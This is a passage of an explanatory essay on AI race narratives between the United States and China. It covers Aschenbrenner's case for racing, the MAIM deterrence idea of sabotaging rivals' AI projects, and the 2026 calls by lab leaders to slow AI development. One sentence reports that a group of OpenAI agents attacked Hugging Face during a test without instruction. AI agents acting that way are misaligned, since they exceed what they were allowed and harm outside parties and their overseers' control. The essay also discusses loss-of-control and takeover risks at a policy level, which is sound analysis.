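The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* reports that officials in 2021 and 2022 first wanted to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI, but came to focus on China, which might misuse it or might reach AGI first and gain some unspecified advantage. Their policy then was to help American companies pursue AGI and to slow China down.

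According to *Transformer*, three ideas became popular among American policymakers after ChatGPT's release: that AGI would come soon, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". The last phrase is Bostrom's. This is good evidence that his vocabulary reached officials, though *Transformer* shares a main funder with CSET, RAND and much of the field, and its article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. The officials did not adopt Bostrom's advice that developers should collaborate.

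American officials had also worried about Chinese technology for years, and chips matter for ordinary weapons. They would probably have imposed some export controls even without any theory of superintelligence.

### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had also worked for the FTX Future Fund, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It is the clearest example of the classic arguments being used to call for a race. He extrapolated the growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency and concluded that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He argued that copies of such a system could then do AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year or less, and that the resulting superintelligence would decide any war. He therefore wanted the United States to secure its laboratories against spies, build enormous data centres,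 and eventually run a government project to reach superintelligence before China.

He presented the race as a way to be safe, because a country with a two-year lead, unlike one with a two-month lead, could use some of that time to make its systems controllable. Armstrong's model supports this reasoning as long as the rival does not react. If a public effort to win raises enmity from 0.6 to 1, the leader needs a lead of 0.5 to be as careful as it was with a lead of 0.3.

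Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use two of Aschenbrenner's own assumptions to argue against a race to superintelligence: that it would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states want above all to survive. If both are true, a rival that sees an American project about to succeed has a strong reason to attack it. Haste also makes the developers more likely to lose control of what they build. If the project succeeds, whoever runs it would hold power that no court or election could check. A reader can reject this argument by doubting that superintelligence would be decisive, but then the race matters much less.

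The essay was widely read. Transformer reports that Aschenbrenner then started a hedge fund, which now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. Aschenbrenner had predicted such a project five months earlier, but the timing alone does not show that the commissioners took the idea from him.

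The evidence is firmer for a later text, *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which a race with China ends in catastrophe. In a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. But when asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

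### Deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement that January telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The paper, however, argues against an American attempt to win superintelligence outright. Its central idea is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, which Hatz describes as an adaptation of mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed. The reasoning goes as follows:

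1. A state that is close to superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it keeps control of the system it can dominate them, and if it loses control they may all die.
2. The rivals therefore won't wait to find out. They have a strong reason to stop the project.
3. They can do so fairly cheaply. They might spy on the developers, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack the power supply, and finally bomb the data centre.
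4. Every state knows this, so no state can expect a bid for dominance to succeed.
5. States are therefore better off if they don't try, and they may come to accept inspections that prove they aren't trying.

Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that this situation already largely exists. They want governments to make it more stable by saying clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities. Alongside deterrence, they want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to strengthen America's economy and chip supply.

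MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because it relies on prevention rather than retaliation. A submarine can retaliate after its country has been hit, but sabotage has to come before the rival finishes its system. An article for Australia's Lowy Institute argues that the enormous advantage of being first removes the stalemate and rewards whoever moves early. It describes a "suicide region" in which both sides know the technology is unsafe but fear each other more, so each government would rather launch an unfinished system than let the other launch first.

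Deterrence also depends on timing. If a system could go from human level to superintelligence in days, as Bostrom thought possible, rivals might not notice until too late. If it takes many years, no state would get far enough ahead to justify bombing it. Deterrence works best between these extremes, and nobody knows how long the transition would take. Spying would help rivals notice in time, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think it would be feasible because the laboratories are poorly protected. But weak security helps terrorists and thieves too, whom another part of the strategy is meant to keep out. Better algorithms could also let a state do the work in smaller data centres that are harder to find.

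Some of the historical work that Hatz reviews suggests what MAIM would need to succeed. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure of the Baruch Plan to Soviet suspicion that it would make American dominance permanent. They think the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. MAIM tries to create that mutual vulnerability for AI, but Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that an agreement is likely until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean. Stafford and colleagues (2022), whom Hatz also reviews, model a technology race and find that it is especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched, and that investment in safety can raise the risk by encouraging states to deploy immature systems sooner.

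Specialists also disagree about whether moving fast is dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps makes a case that speed could be stabilising, because the uncertain period before AGI may be the most dangerous. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection about competitors who cut corners.

### Is China racing?

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which argued that the story of a race between the United States and China towards a decisive strategic advantage was false but could become self-fulfilling.

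The evidence he and his co-authors collected, much of it in the *Transformer* article, is mostly about what the Chinese government has not done. Its main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, aims to get AI into factories, services and public administration, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious national attempt at AGI would require. Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, but they have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

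This shows that Beijing's public plans are not a bid for superintelligence. It can't rule out a secret project or a change of mind, and the Chinese government might start such a project because it sees the Americans racing. One Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the first line of Trump's AI Action Plan, which declares a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety measures. This is a single anecdote, but it describes the effect that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned about seven years earlier.

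American officials have also continued to promote a race with China while rejecting the idea that AGI is imminent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called that idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He and his colleagues wanted to win by selling American technology to as much of the world as possible. The administration planned to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Amodei said this was "mortgaging our future as a country". Senator Ted Cruz argued at the same event that beating China should come before regulating AI. Beliefs about superintelligence can't explain the race rhetoric of officials who reject them. Those beliefs mattered most under Biden, when they helped to shape the export controls, and later among company heads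 such as Amodei.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures at launch, and Willison later counted 1,324. Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki signed it. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

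The signatories worried about AI systems that improve their own successors and about competition that keeps companies from waiting. Good and Vinge had described these dangers decades earlier, but many signatories had by then seen both happen and could have formed these worries without reading either writer.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the companies wanted help because all of them might be safer if they slowed down together, but any company that slowed alone would lose ground. The day after the letter appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. The US government had already held back individual products. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined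 its capabilities.

Amodei went further in September. He had come to believe that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models' capabilities, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test without being instructed to. He warned, according to the Indian Express, that within six to twelve months more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought even one or two extra years of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

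His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to its own staff's, so that they could check whether it follows its stated practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. The first step addresses a condition for cooperation that Dafoe listed in 2018, which is that others can easily check compliance. The second may need the government's help, because an agreement among the leading companies to hold back their products could break competition law.

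Amodei's plan still includes part of the race, because he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore wants tighter controls on chips. This may be the only kind of slowdown that an American government would accept. But Beijing would have to trust a plan designed to keep it behind, the same feature that Boudreaux and colleagues thought had doomed the Baruch Plan.

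Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would protect the public from misuse, but it would do little about the danger that worried Amodei most, since companies would still use their best systems to build better ones. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to expand.

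Neither government welcomed the proposal. According to the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown and said "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The voluntary White House accord and the dialogue with Beijing came later in September, but neither limited the pace of development.

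In November Amodei published the second part of his essay, with principles for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei named five elements an effective law would need at minimum, and that he opposed a broad federal ban on state rules.
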